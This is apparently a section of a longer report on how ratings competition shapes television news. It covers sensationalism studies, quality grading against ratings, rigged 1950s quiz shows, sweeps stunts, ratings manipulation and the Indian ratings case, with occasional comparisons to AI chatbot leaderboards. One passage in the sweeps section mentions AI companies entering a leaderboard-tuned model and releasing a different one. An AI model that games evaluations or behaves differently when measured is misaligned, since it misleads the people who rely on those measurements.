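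The distinction between technique and subject is important because critics often treat livelier presentation as proof of emptier news. Dutch producers changed their presentation a good deal while covering much the same mix of subjects. However, subject categories are a crude measure of substance, since a pensions item is coded the same way whether the reporter explains the reform or just films a worried pensioner. Politicians and experts appeared about as often as before, which suggests that personal stories had not displaced them, but the coders did not record how much these speakers explained.

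### Seven markets in the same months

A later study reduced the problem of changing technology by comparing seven markets over the same period. In *Competitive pressure and arousing television news*, Hendriks Vettehen, Zhou and colleagues (2012) coded 3,028 stories from 12 programmes broadcast on the same 14 days between September and November 2007. They assume that stations in all seven markets had similar access to digital editing by then.

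They judged competitive pressure by the number of major newscasts, the size of the market and the degree of government control. France, the Netherlands, Taiwan and Hong Kong counted as high-pressure markets, and mainland China and the Dutch-speaking and French-speaking parts of Belgium as low-pressure ones. Coders looked for six features likely to excite viewers. The table gives the share of stories with a dramatic subject and how many times per minute the other five features appeared.

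| Feature | Western Europe, low pressure | Western Europe, high pressure | Chinese-speaking markets, low pressure | Chinese-speaking markets, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic subject | 45% | 41% | 3% | 28% |
| Dramatic pictures | 1.3 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Camera shots | 11.4 | 14.4 | 18.6 | 14.4 |
| Decorative transitions | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| People presented as the human face of an issue | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
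| Anonymous members of the public speaking | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

The Dutch pattern also appears across Western Europe. High-pressure newscasts cut to a new shot about every 4.2 seconds, compared with 5.3 seconds elsewhere, and featured more than twice as many people illustrating an issue with their own lives. They did not cover more dramatic subjects. Decorative transitions such as fades and wipes were the exception on style, as they were almost twice as common in the Belgian markets. The article counts all six features as supporting its main prediction, but its averages for all seven markets show the opposite for transitions, with 0.7 per minute under high pressure and 1.2 under low.

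In the Chinese-speaking markets, the share of dramatic subjects did rise with competition, from 3% to 28%. But all the low-pressure stories came from a single programme, the state broadcaster's evening news in mainland China. The Chinese government closely controls that newscast, so its lack of crime and scandal probably has little to do with ratings.

The European comparison is more useful, though it covers only four markets, each with two major newscasts. The researchers rated competition higher in France and the Netherlands, mainly because they have more viewers and each had a cable news channel. If French and Dutch editors simply like faster cutting than Belgian ones, that difference in taste would look like an effect of competition. Coding thousands of stories reduces the error in each country's average, but the comparison still rests on only four countries.

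The effects were also modest, with competitive pressure accounting for no more than 4% of the variation between stories in any one feature across all seven markets. Private ownership made little difference to subject matter in Western Europe, where 44% of stories on private stations and 42% on partly public ones had dramatic subjects. But the private stations cut slightly faster and used more decorative transitions.

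### Closer contests and investigative reporting

Jesse Abdenour, a journalism researcher and former television reporter, found that competition could also encourage expensive and serious work. Abdenour analysed newscasts that American local stations broadcast between 2013 and 2015, and reported that stations in more competitive markets were more likely to produce investigative journalism and to do it well. Of all the factors Abdenour tested, competition had the strongest association with investigative output. The research covered 80 stations and a survey of 165 journalists, according to NewsLab's summary of the version published in 2018.

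The measure of competition was how similar the stations' audience shares were. If three stations in one city have 30%, 28% and 27% of the audience, and three in another have 50%, 20% and 10%, the first city is more competitive. Reporters told Abdenour that an investigation gives a station something unique to promote. This is a reason to differ from rivals, whereas the race-to-the-bottom argument depends on stations winning by copying whatever is cheap and popular.

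Lee Zurik's reporting for WVUE in New Orleans, a highly competitive market, shows what these stories can achieve. In 2016 he exposed questionable practices at some of the largest American insurance companies, and his reports led to changes in state law. Counting crime stories and close-ups would not measure the value of this work.

Stations also label stories "investigative" when they are not. In *The Face of Investigative News* (2015), the dissertation that seems to have begun this project, Abdenour found that stations presented about one in five long stories as investigative, while only about one in nine met the definition. Fewer than half of the labelled stories met it. Competition could therefore lead to more investigations, more use of the label, or both. NewsLab reports that closer competition was associated with more labelled stories and more genuine investigations.

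The dissertation also weakens the main finding. It covered 398 long stories from 80 stations, and neither competition nor market size significantly predicted how much investigative work a station did. If the 2018 article used the same newscasts, as the number of stations suggests, the finding depends on how Abdenour measured competition or set up the statistical analysis, and is much weaker evidence than two independent studies would be.

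Even a firm result would not show that close competition causes stations to do more investigative reporting. A city with several well-funded newsrooms might have both evenly matched stations and more investigative reporters. *Study*, a summary from Abdenour's own university, the University of Oregon, also reports that newsrooms focused on profit were less likely to focus on investigations. It found more investigative work at stations owned by publicly traded corporations, though critics usually expect such owners to cut it.

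### What counts as competition and quality

Abdenour's and Zaller's findings could both be right. A newscast can run one strong investigation a week and fill the other evenings with reports of car crashes. Counting investigations would show an improvement, while measuring the share of time given to public affairs would show a decline.

They also mean different things by competition. Zaller mostly counts how many similar programmes are available at the same hour, while Abdenour looks at how evenly stations divide the audience. A big city may have a dozen newscasts but one station that always draws the most viewers. A small city may have two stations with nearly equal audiences, each with good reason to pay for a story the other lacks. The big city is more competitive by Zaller's measure, and the small one is more competitive by Abdenour's.

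Quality is even harder to measure. Zaller compared 20 American markets using scores from the Project for Excellence in Journalism, a research group, and found that larger markets had worse television news. This supports the theory less than it seems to, because the scores are based mainly on depth, balance and the number and expertise of sources, with little weight given to the subject. Zaller objects to the measure for this reason in *Market Demand for Civic Affairs News*, noting that a well-sourced report on an axe murder could score higher than a dull one about the city council. The comparison may show that big-city stations reported less thoroughly, but it provides little evidence of whether they neglected politics.

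In the same exercise, newspapers with larger circulations won more Pulitzer prizes. Zaller thinks this is because most newspapers had no local rival and so could maintain high standards. A second test, on 67 newspapers, measured the ratio of front-page stories about President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky to those about Bosnia, the budget deficit and similar subjects. The ratio was 59% higher in cities with competing dailies, but competition had essentially no effect once Zaller allowed for the presence of a tabloid in the market. Serious newspapers seem to have competed on serious reporting until one paper chose a different strategy.

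Other researchers measure how much airtime stations give to a type of programme, as Michael Yan and Philip Napoli did for local public affairs programmes on American television stations. A station can do well on this measure by airing a discussion at dawn on Sunday, regardless of what is in its evening news.

Competition can also affect how much news stations broadcast. Using viewing figures and advertising prices, *The news hour* estimates that American markets had on average 7.4 fewer local newscasts than would maximise total television viewing, a shortfall equal to 12.8% of local stations' broadcasts in the evening news hours. About a third of the shortfall came from stations taking viewers from each other. For example, if a station gains 20,000 homes by replacing its news with a quiz, but 18,000 of them were already watching a rival, the total audience grows by only 2,000. Most of the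 remaining shortfall reflects the value advertisers put on news and entertainment audiences. The estimate treats the most-watched schedule as the best, though it may not be the most informative.

### Public broadcasters and commercial television

Public broadcasters face less pressure over ratings when their income does not depend on advertising. Zaller reports that the BBC gave British viewers more information about candidates' positions during the 1987 election than NBC gave Americans in 1984. When commercial rivals offered lighter election coverage in the 1990s, the BBC hardly changed its own. One BBC editor called it a "fantastic luxury" that nobody would judge a good programme by a drop in ratings.

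Zaller expected the BBC to follow its rivals eventually, and thought it too early to count this case against the theory. But Zaller wrongly dated the first commercial competition to the 1980s. ITV, Britain's first commercial channel, had carried news since 1955. The BBC had therefore kept its serious election coverage through four decades of competition, most likely because its income was secure.

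In *Media System, Public Knowledge and Democracy* (2009), James Curran, Shanto Iyengar and two colleagues compared Denmark and Finland, where public broadcasters were strong, with Britain's mixed system and the mainly commercial one in the United States. They coded news coverage and tested what adults in each country knew about current affairs. Americans knew less about serious international news than people in the other three countries. The knowledge gap between more and less educated people was also widest in the United States.

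This is better evidence of whether people were well informed than a count of close-ups. But it is poor evidence about cause, because the four countries also differ in schooling, inequality and size. People in a small European country may have more reason to follow events abroad than people in Ohio, even if they watch the same newscast. The test also measured what people knew, which depends on what they chose to watch and how much they remembered, as well as on the accuracy of the news.

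Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei studied causation more directly in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), using the uneven spread of Silvio Berlusconi's commercial channels across Italy in the early 1980s. The channels grew out of local stations, and because of transmitter locations and mountains, some towns received them years before similar towns nearby. People in a town did not choose its terrain, so later differences between such towns are more likely to be caused by the television they could watch.

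Towns that got Berlusconi's television channels earlier gave his party a larger share of the vote in 1994, when he first ran for office, and the difference persisted in later elections. People who had access to the channels as children also did worse in reading and mathematics tests as adults and were less involved in civic life. Older viewers seem instead to have changed their votes because they grew used to the channels and later got their news from them.

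Of these studies, the Italian one provides the strongest causal evidence. It shows that commercial entertainment can have lasting effects on what people learn and how they vote. But Berlusconi's channels carried almost no news until 1991, so early viewers mostly saw films, cartoons and game shows. The study therefore does not test whether competition made Italian newscasts less accurate.

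## Which news content wins viewers

Researchers match the content of news programmes to audience figures to find out whether newsrooms that add close-ups or crime stories are giving viewers what they want. American local stations that did better journalism do not seem to have lost viewers, and may have gained a few. But detailed viewing records and experiments with headlines show that cultural conflict and negative wording also attract attention. None of this research directly tested whether audiences reward accuracy.

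### Grading local news

From 1998 to 2002, the Project for Excellence in Journalism, whose scores Zaller used to compare cities, studied which news content wins viewers. Its coders graded nearly 34,000 stories from 154 stations in 50 of the country's 210 television markets. In each round they watched about ten half-hour newscasts per station, half of them from a sweeps week.

A team of local television journalists defined quality, and researchers turned their definition into a scoring system. A story scored well if it dealt with a wider issue, involved original reporting, cited several well-qualified sources, gave more than one point of view and mattered to local people. Stations also gained points for covering a wide range of subjects. According to the Project for Excellence in Journalism (1999), a story earned no points for its subject, pace, music or camera work. Zaller complained that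 the scoring ignored a story's subject.

The designers listed accuracy among their main values, but coders counted a report's sources and did not check its facts. A report that quoted three experts could therefore score highly even if all three were wrong.

To measure commercial success, the project looked at whether each station's ratings had risen or fallen over 12 sweeps periods, which cover three years. The link with quality varied a good deal:

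- In the first round, the best of the 61 stations were more likely to succeed than fail, but the worst were just as likely to succeed, according to Pew Research Center's *Local TV News Project 1998* (1999).
- In 1999, ratings were rising at half of the ten best stations and three of the ten worst. Across all 59 stations the difference was small, with ratings rising at 44% of those graded A or B and 39% of those graded D or F.
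- Over the first three rounds together, 64% of A stations were gaining, nearly double the figure for most other grades, according to Pew Research Center's *Local TV News Project 2000* (2000).
- Over all five rounds, the figure for A stations was down to 47%. The Project for Excellence in Journalism (2002) reported 41% for B stations and 38% or 39% for each of the lower grades.

Only about 15 stations earned an A in the first three rounds, and 12 did in 2002. With so few stations, a lead of six to nine points could easily be due to chance. In *How Strong is the Case for Quality?*, their article for the project, Pertilla and Belt (2002) acknowledged that A stations were not the most successful group in either of the last two rounds. B stations did best in 2001 and D stations in 2002.

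Belt and Just (2008), in *The Local News Story*, analysed 33,911 stories from the project. They allowed for each newscast's time slot, the programme before it, the station's network and the size of its market, according to Pacific Standard's *Local News*. Better newscasts still had higher ratings in both the early and late evening. Election coverage that focused on who was winning did not build an audience.

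The project's own statistical analysis measured how well stations kept their lead-in, the audience a newscast inherits from the programme before it. Stations that used more authoritative sources improved their retention of this audience by 10%, and those that did more original reporting improved it by 6%. Making stories more relevant to local people improved it by only 1%.

It is hard to tell whether quality caused any of this success, because the project measured most of the ratings before it graded the newscasts. In the last round, Pew Research Center's *Local TV News Project 2002* (2002) compared ratings from February 1999 to November 2001 with newscasts broadcast between March and July 2002. That comparison makes sense only if a station's quality stays much the same for years, and some stations changed quickly. WCCO in Minneapolis, for example, went from an F to a B in one year. Successful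 stations can also afford more reporters, so high ratings may lead to good journalism as well as result from it.

### Why good stations could lose ratings

TV Technology's *News You Can Lose* pointed out that 11 of the 12 stations graded A in 2002 had flat or falling ratings. News directors told the magazine the sample was too small. KMGH in Denver received the only F, although it had won six regional Emmys for reporting. Its news director complained that the coders had watched five of the thousands of hours the station broadcast in a year.

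The magazine's count is compatible with the project's claim that quality sells. The 47% figure covers five years, and the A stations did much better in the early rounds than in 2002. The 2002 chart also used one symbol for both flat and slightly rising ratings, so some of the 11 may have gained a little.

By 2000, most of the stations studied (128 of 178) had lost ratings over three years. A station can do better than its rivals and still lose ratings if fewer people are watching television. Suppose 60% of homes have a set on and 9% of all homes are watching one station. The station's rating is 9, and its share, the percentage of sets in use that are tuned to it, is 15%. If only 50% of homes have a set on and the station's rating falls to 8, its share rises to 16%. Over the five years, 52% of A stations gained share, a higher percentage than in any other grade.

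But a general decline doesn't explain why D stations had the best ratings trend in 2002. That result is good evidence against the claim that quality reliably raises ratings. It is weak evidence that quality drives viewers away, because A stations did best over the full five years.

Pertilla and Belt suggested that ratings alone might no longer capture success, and put more weight on the lead-in, which compares a newscast's audience with that of the programme before it. In 2002, 11 of the 12 A stations gained viewers on this measure, but much of this is due to the time of day. All 14 newscasts shown at five or six o'clock gained viewers, probably because people were getting home from work, and all 14 happened to have an A or a B. The table, calculated from the project's list of stations, shows the results without the early newscasts.

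| Grade in 2002 | Gained on the lead-in, all newscasts | Gained on the lead-in, 10 and 11 p.m. only |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11 of 12 | 4 of 5 |
| B | 15 of 22 | 8 of 15 |
| C | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| D or F | 3 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

The higher-quality late newscasts still did somewhat better, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Belt and Just's analysis is more convincing here because it allowed for the time slot.

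Good journalism may also need good presentation. In 2000 the Chicago station WBBM tried a serious newscast with the presenter Carol Marin, and dropped it after eight and a half months. Belt and Just blamed dark sets, bland graphics and long shots of people talking. The project blamed the mix of story lengths, with 27% of stories running for more than two minutes and nearly half lasting 30 seconds or less. Both explanations came after the failure, so they are weak evidence. Eye-catching visuals did not attract viewers by themselves either, according to the project's book, *We Interrupt This Newscast* (2007), which also found that a story's subject was a poor guide to ratings.

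More recent evidence also suggests that different strategies can work. *Can They Do Good and Still Do Well?* (Patterson, 2025) surveyed 325 American stations. Those that strongly emphasised breaking news, such as crime and accidents, made up 35% of all stations and 52% of the top-rated ones. But 61% of stations that strongly emphasised local government and community issues reported a growing audience share, more than any other group. In markets with only two stations, those with this emphasis ranked first 75% of the time.

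That last figure probably comes from a dozen stations or fewer. The survey also relied on stations to report their own performance, and 48% said they had gained share while only 13% said they had lost it. Since a station can gain share only if others lose it, some stations probably overstated their performance, though Patterson's sample included more leading stations than usual, which may explain part of the gap.

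### How viewers judge sensational stories

Ratings depend on many things besides content, including the presenters and viewers' habits. In *The influence of sensationalist features in television news stories*, Kleemans, Hendriks Vettehen and colleagues (2017) avoided these other factors by asking people to judge individual reports. Their 288 participants were well-educated Dutch adults, and each watched four reports from the public broadcaster NOS.

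Half the reports had arousing content, such as a fire, a riot or a murder, and half covered calmer subjects, such as the economy or nature. Within each group, half had tabloid packaging, which meant music, decorative transitions and about 14 shots a minute, compared with 8 in the plainer reports. Participants rated how informative, objective, credible and reliable each report was on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged these ratings to measure perceived quality and measured perceived sensationalism separately.

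Viewers gave arousing reports 4.96 for quality and calm ones 5.20. The difference was largest among people aged 30 to 50, who gave arousing reports 4.67 and calm ones 5.12. People over 60 scored the two kinds almost identically. Kleemans and colleagues had expected older viewers to be the most critical, and suggest that this generation may trust NOS.

Packaging had no detectable effect on perceived quality. It made the calm reports seem more sensational, but made little difference to reports already about fires and murders. If this holds more generally, a producer can add music and faster cutting without making the news seem less reliable. However, two earlier American experiments, led by the communication researcher Maria Grabe, found that tabloid packaging made reports less believable. Kleemans and colleagues think their result may differ because Dutch tabloid features are milder.

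The quarter-point penalty for arousing content is small on a seven-point scale, and it may not be a penalty for sensationalism. The arousing and calm reports were about different events, so viewers may have been right to find a story about the Port of Rotterdam more informative than one about a house fire. The participants also did not have to choose what to watch, and someone could rate the port report more highly but still prefer to watch the fire.

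### What keeps people from changing channel

Viewing records show what people watch when they are free to change the channel or turn off the set. *The Business of the Culture War* (Noy and Rao, 2026) uses second-by-second data from smart televisions and set-top boxes on whether a set is on and which channel it shows. The paper compares coverage of economic issues, such as jobs and taxes, with coverage of cultural issues, such as crime, immigration, race and gender.

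Noy and Rao compared segments within the same show. Comparing different shows would be misleading, because a popular presenter might happen to talk more about immigration. Suppose some viewers join a Fox News programme on a Thursday evening in June during an economic segment, and others join during a cultural one. The researchers adjust for that day's news and for how long people usually watch that show at that time, on that weekday and in that month. If viewers still leave sooner during the economic segment, its content is probably the reason.

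Viewers left cable news sooner during economic segments than during cultural ones. In *How media incentives stoked the culture war*, Noy explained to Grossmann (2025) that when a channel switched from cultural to economic coverage, it lost fewer viewers to rival news channels, but more viewers left for entertainment or turned the television off. The second effect was larger, so cultural coverage produced a bigger audience overall.

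This is good evidence for Hamilton's argument about marginal viewers, because most people in the data watched whole episodes and the differences came from the minority who might switch. The finding may also explain why cable channels cover more cultural conflict than the older broadcast networks. Cable channels have to fill 24 hours a day with news and compete with entertainment for most of that time, while broadcast networks show news for only an hour or two.

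Editors choose which stories to run, and statistical controls can't fully correct for this weakness in the study. Editors may run a cultural story when something dramatic has happened and an economic one when little else is available. Viewers might then be responding to the strength of the story rather than its subject.

Even if the effect is entirely due to the subject, it does not show that viewers prefer style to substance, because immigration and crime are important public issues that a channel can cover accurately or inaccurately. But the study suggests that competing for a large audience can distort the public's sense of what matters. Noy and Rao estimate that cable news accounts for about a third of the increase since 1996 in the importance Americans give cultural issues relative to economic ones. They compared places where Fox News and MSNBC had lower or higher channel numbers, since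 people flicking through channels watch the lower numbers more.

Noy and Rao contrast the channels with politicians, who care about their margin over an opponent. Winning over an opponent's supporter improves a candidate's margin by two votes, while persuading a non-voter to turn out improves it by only one. Arena's scoring is closer to an election, because a model gains only by beating the answer beside it, not by drawing new people to the site. The cable channels' incentive applies more to a company that wants people to spend longer with its chatbot.

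### Headlines tested on random visitors

In the 2010s, the website Upworthy routinely tested different presentations of the same story, which none of these viewing studies did. Its editors wrote several headlines for a story, and the site showed each one to a random group of visitors to see which drew the most clicks.

Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed 22,743 of these experiments in *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023). The experiments covered about 105,000 versions of stories, which were shown more than 370 million times and clicked about 5.7 million times. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it.

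The 2.3% increase is relative to a low starting point. Visitors clicked on about 15 of every 1,000 headlines they saw, so one more negative word brought roughly one extra click per 2,800 showings. No reader would notice this, but a site that tests thousands of headlines and keeps the most-clicked ones would gradually accumulate negative headlines. This selection pressure works even if no editor intends to be negative.

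These experiments are the closest parallel in news to a head-to-head vote. Versions of the same story competed directly, visitors were assigned to them at random, and every version came from the same site, so reputation could not favour one over another. Researchers have none of these advantages when they study television newscasts. The parallel is imperfect because each visitor, unlike an Arena voter, saw only one version and clicked before reading the story.

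Upworthy's editors also chose the words, so a negative headline might have differed from its rivals in other ways, such as being more specific. A negative headline isn't necessarily misleading, since the gloomiest version of a story about a preventable death may be the most accurate. The experiments show that wording affects what people choose when the story is the same, but they don't show that people prefer a false headline to a true one.

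### Choosing, watching and valuing

A click shows what someone expects to like. Viewing time shows whether they stayed, though they may have stayed out of habit or to see the weather forecast. A quality score shows what they think of the story when a researcher asks. These measures can differ for the same person, who might click on an alarming headline, leave after a minute, and tell a researcher that they prefer serious news.

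Broadcasters and their critics tend to cite whichever measure suits them. Mike Devlin, news director at KHOU in Houston, defended local television by pointing out that *America's Funniest Home Videos* got twice the rating of a Senate debate. But when the Project for Excellence in Journalism ran focus groups in Atlanta and Tucson in 1999, viewers laughed at stations that boasted about their helicopters, and one said, "It's not important to be first. Get the story straight."

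People in focus groups may want to sound more serious than they are, but ratings aren't a truer measure of what they want. Someone who watches home videos after a long day may still want accurate news when deciding how to vote, and would be worse off if the news became more like the videos.

An Arena vote falls between choosing content and valuing it. It is better informed than a click on a headline, but voters usually cast it before acting on either answer. Asking the same voters a week later whether the advice worked would come closer to measuring accuracy, and could produce a different winner.

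## How broadcasters gamed the ratings

A broadcaster whose income depends on its measured audience can raise its ratings by changing its programmes all year, changing them only in the weeks when audiences are measured, or falsifying the figures. People call all three gaming the ratings, but they affect viewers differently. A year-round change affects everyone who watches, for better or worse. Special programming in the measured weeks makes those weeks a poor guide to the rest of the year. A broadcaster can falsify the figures without changing its programmes.

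Individual employees can also gain from higher ratings. Beville worked in broadcast research for more than 50 years, much of that time at NBC. In *Audience Ratings* (1988), he wrote that ratings determined performers' pay, executives' bonuses and ultimately whether news managers kept their jobs.

### Rigged quiz shows

In the 1950s, producers of American quiz shows manipulated the programmes rather than the audience count. Advertisers had a lot of control over television at the time. Beville explains that early radio advertisers bought airtime and programmes separately, and so acted as their own producers, an arrangement that carried over to television. The cosmetics company Revlon sponsored *The $64,000 Question*, which became a huge hit in 1955, and Revlon's sales rose sharply. The show's producers later testified that Revlon executives told them at weekly meetings which contestants they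 wanted to keep.

Producers tested contestants before the broadcast, then chose questions they knew a contestant could or couldn't answer, which let them help a favourite without revealing any answers. NBC's *Twenty-One* went further and gave contestants the answers. On the show, two contestants in soundproof booths raced to 21 points by answering questions worth between one and eleven. The first broadcast, in 1956, was honest, but it was dull because the contestants got so many questions wrong. The producer Dan Enright later recalled that the sponsor was furious, and that he decided to fix the show from then on. Along with the answers, he and his colleague Albert Freedman gave contestants coaching on when to hesitate and mop their brows.

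Herb Stempel won for six weeks before the producers ordered him to lose. He gave a wrong answer about a film he knew well and lost to Charles Van Doren, a Columbia University teacher from a famous literary family. Van Doren became a national celebrity, and NBC gave him a job.

Contestants, rather than viewers, exposed the fraud. In 1958 a contestant on another quiz, *Dotto*, complained to its sponsor, Colgate-Palmolive, that the show was fixed. *Dotto* was then the highest-rated daytime programme in television history, and it went off the air that August without explanation. A House of Representatives subcommittee held hearings in 1959. One *Twenty-One* contestant produced registered letters containing the answers, which he had posted to himself before the broadcasts. Van Doren admitted that he had received answers too. Network executives said the producers had deceived them along with the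 public.

Rigging a quiz was not a crime, so prosecutors could only charge people with lying about it under oath. Congress banned it in 1960 by amending the Communications Act. According to *Broadcast Contests*, by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the ban covers giving contestants "special and secret assistance" and bribing or intimidating them into holding back, if the aim is to decide the result in advance. The FCC also became more active in regulating broadcasters' contests, according to *The Federal Regulation of Broadcast Station Contests*.

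The quiz shows are unusually clear evidence that competition for an audience can lead producers to deceive it. The ratings were genuine, since millions of people were watching. Viewers wanted suspense and likeable champions, and they had almost no chance of noticing that the contests were rigged. This evidence applies less directly to news, because rivals can check a news report more easily than a conversation in an entertainment producer's office. The remedy would also be hard to copy for news. Congress could ban rigged contests in a few sentences because a contest is either fixed or it isn't, but a ban on slanted or shallow reporting would need someone to judge every story.

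### Special programmes for the sweeps

The sweeps fall in February, May, July and November. Next TV's *Sweeps Mentality Still Part of Stations DNA* traces the name to Nielsen's practice of "sweeping" the country with paper diaries. According to The Week's *TV's phony ratings game*, Nielsen sent diaries to 100,000 people in each period and asked them to record their viewing every 15 minutes. A good month could raise a station's advertising prices until the next sweeps.

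Stations therefore saved their most eye-catching material for those months. In November 2004 a presenter at WOIO in Cleveland took off her clothes to report on a nude photography project. But stations also saved serious work. WPRI in Providence spent three months investigating a state fraud unit that it accused of fraud, and ran the story on the opening night of the November 2009 sweeps in a newscast without advertisements. The sweeps may have helped pay for that investigation, since the station's manager called it the largest investment in an investigative story during his eight years there.

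Special programming did draw viewers away from cable, at least in the evening entertainment hours. Dave Zornow used meters that ran all year in several large cities to compare the sweeps of February and November 1992 with the months before them. The average evening rating for cable and other non-broadcast viewing fell by as much as a third during the sweeps. An advertiser who relied on sweeps figures would have overestimated the broadcasters' usual audience. If a programme has a rating of 8 in the sweeps and 7 in an ordinary month, an advertiser who pays for 8 pays about 14% too much.

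Stunts in the news seem to have worked less well. Hank Price, who managed television stations for 30 years, wrote for NewsLab that most of the special sweeps reports he had tracked at several stations had little or no long-term effect on ratings. They also took staff and money away from the daily news. Potter (2001), in *From Silly to Shameless*, noted that stations from Salt Lake City to Washington lost viewers in that February's sweeps despite their stunts. In 2000 the Pew Research Center reported that gimmicks, including ratings stunts, were the surest way for a newscast to lose its lead-in audience. That finding came from only 28 stations, and struggling stations may be more likely to try stunts.

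Price thought stations kept making these reports because nobody had a better idea. Fear of rivals probably contributed. If every station in a city runs a lurid series, they may gain no advantage over each other, but a manager who drops the series while rivals keep theirs risks losing viewers during the month used to set advertising prices.

Little research has measured how much the news changed during sweeps. Abdul (1989), in *The effects of sweeps*, timed every item in the late newscasts of five Chicago stations during one sweeps week and one ordinary week. The amounts of hard and soft news both differed significantly between the two weeks. However, Abdul tested for a difference in either direction, and with only one week of each kind, a single big event could account for the result. Sinner (2005), in *Sensationalism in local TV news*, noted that there was still a gap in research on whether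 sensationalism rises during ratings periods, and compared ratings and non-ratings periods at four Las Vegas stations.

The Project for Excellence in Journalism has the data for a much stronger test. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* confirms that the project paired a sweeps week with an ordinary week every year. Comparing the two weeks at the same station would remove most differences between stations, and using all five years would prevent any single event from dominating the result.

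If brief measurement periods cause stunts, year-round measurement should reduce them. By 2009 about two dozen of the largest American markets had or were about to get meters that recorded who was watching every day, and Next TV reported that outrageous stunts had become less common there. In 2013 a consultant said in TVNewsCheck's *Stations No Longer Saving Best For Sweeps* that stations were replacing bizarre sweeps stories with serious investigations all year. Both reports fit the prediction, but they relied on people in the business, and smartphones were changing local news at the same time.

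Sweeps still take place, and Price explains that advertising agencies still give those months more weight when they forecast audiences. In *ABC13 Houston dominates November 2026 ratings sweeps*, McGuff (2026) reported that the station KTRK won every local news slot and that its 6 a.m. programme drew 78% more adults aged 25 to 54 than its nearest rival.

A station that behaves differently during the sweeps exploits the difference between what is measured and what viewers usually get. AI companies can do the same by entering a model tuned for the leaderboard and releasing a different one. Continuous measurement removes this difference for television, but not the incentive to please viewers. It may even spread the stunts over the whole year, if they attract enough viewers to cover their cost.

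### Appeals to the measured homes

Some stations tried to influence the people who filled in the diaries. The industry called this "hypoing", a term that also covers other efforts to inflate a measured audience. The Los Angeles Times' *Boosting Audiences* describes several cases from 1986 and 1987:

- KABC in Los Angeles ran an eight-part news series about Nielsen families during the May sweeps. Rivals said the subject was bound to attract those families, and Nielsen cancelled some of the results.
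- KARE in Minneapolis posted a "research" survey to homes across the city, with a letter asking people to watch Channel 11 as often as possible for a week. The station insisted that the research was genuine.
- WITI in Milwaukee offered $1 million in prizes, including a Rolls-Royce, and read out the contest questions between 5:30 and 10 p.m. so that people had to watch.

Complaints to Arbitron, then Nielsen's main competitor, rose 70% in four years, reaching 206 in 1986. Most came from rival stations, which had an interest in complaining, so the figure is only a rough guide to how common the practice was.

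Nielsen forbids stations from appealing directly to its sample households, but it has seldom imposed a severe penalty. All Access' *Nielsen to Radio Don't Boast and Post* lists some of the milder penalties for radio stations, such as printing a notice or moving a station's figures out of their usual place in the table. A Minneapolis station executive told the Los Angeles Times that such notices had a negligible effect because advertisers still bought airtime based on the ratings.

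Broadcasting & Cable's *Duel Over Delisting* reports only two cases in which Nielsen had dropped a station from its results completely. The first was KSWB in San Diego, in November 2000. According to Next TV's *Nielsen chastises KSWB-TV*, the station had mailed out about 75,000 videotapes with a card asking Nielsen homes to watch the station and write its name in their diaries. The other was KZTV in Corpus Christi, which had shown a picture resembling a Nielsen diary in short promotional spots. Its owner objected that the spots had run for less than 11 minutes in total and could reach only people who were already watching the station.

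The ratings companies had commercial reasons to be lenient. Beville estimated that advertisers and their agencies paid only about 15% of the cost of broadcast ratings in the 1980s, and broadcasters paid most of the rest. A company that removed a station's figures could lose a customer and face a lawsuit. Congress did not intervene either. *Written Testimony of George W. Ivie* (2009) recounts that a House committee concluded in 1966 that industry self-regulation, with independent audits of the ratings services, was better than legislation.

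Broadcasters can also improve an average by changing which programmes go into it. Rivals accused KABC of giving the weaker second quarter-hour of its late news a different name so that it would not lower the first's rating. Thirty years later, NBC misspelled programme names on nights when it expected a small audience, according to Techdirt's *Comcast/NBC Caught Intentionally Misspelling Show Names To Help Hide Sagging Nielsen Ratings* (2017). If its evening news has a rating of 6 from Monday to Thursday and 4 on Friday, the weekly average is 5.6. Listing Friday's edition as "Nitely News" makes it a separate programme in Nielsen's system and raises the average to 6.

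The misspelling didn't harm viewers, and it probably did little harm to well-informed advertisers. The Benton Institute's *In Networks' Race for Ratings, Chicanery Is on the Schedule* says that experienced buyers insist on paying according to the real ratings, so relabelling is more about bragging rights than money. It can more easily mislead people who know only the published ranking.

### The Indian ratings case

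In October 2020 police in Mumbai alleged that some Indian channels had bribed households used to measure audiences. India's ratings come from the Broadcast Audience Research Council, which is owned by organisations representing broadcasters, advertisers and agencies. Police said people with access to the confidential list of metered homes had paid families a few hundred rupees a month to leave their televisions on particular channels. The police named the news channel Republic TV and two smaller entertainment channels, Fakt Marathi and Box Cinema.

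Republic denied the allegation. The Enforcement Directorate, a national agency that investigates financial crime, reported in 2022 that it had found no evidence against the channel. In 2024 a Mumbai court allowed the state government to withdraw the case, so it never went to trial.

Whatever happened in Mumbai, the method could work for little money. The council measures about 210 million television households through some 55,000 metered homes, so each one represents roughly 3,800 households. If 100 metered homes normally watch a small news channel, paying ten other metered households to leave it on would raise its measured audience by 10%, or 38,000 households, without any change to its news.

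The council stopped publishing weekly ratings for individual news channels that October. It planned to pause for up to three months, but the figures did not return until March 2022, after the government told it to resume. They came back as four-week averages, which make a brief spike less valuable. If a channel's audience jumps by 20% for one week, its four-week average rises by only 5%.

Those 17 months offered a rare chance to see what news channels do without ratings. If weekly competition was driving Indian channels towards shouting matches and crime stories, their coverage should have become less sensational after October 2020 and more sensational again in 2022. Nobody seems to have published a study comparing their content across the three periods. It would have to allow for the pandemic, which dominated the news in 2021. Channels also knew that the ratings would probably return, so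 they still had reason to keep their viewers.

### British appreciation scores

Stricter rules protect a rating from interference, but the rating still measures only how many people watched. Since the 1940s the BBC has also asked people how much they enjoyed its programmes. Members of a large online panel now give each programme they watch a mark out of ten. The BBC multiplies the average by ten to get an appreciation score, and a score of 82 is fairly typical. The body that produces British television ratings once collected these scores for commercial channels too, but stopped in 2002.

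A producer can use the score to defend a programme with a small but enthusiastic audience. It is less useful for comparing programmes, because people mostly rate what they choose to watch. Gardeners may give a gardening programme 88, while a popular drama gets 80 from a much larger and more varied audience. The gardening programme's score would probably fall if everyone had to watch it.

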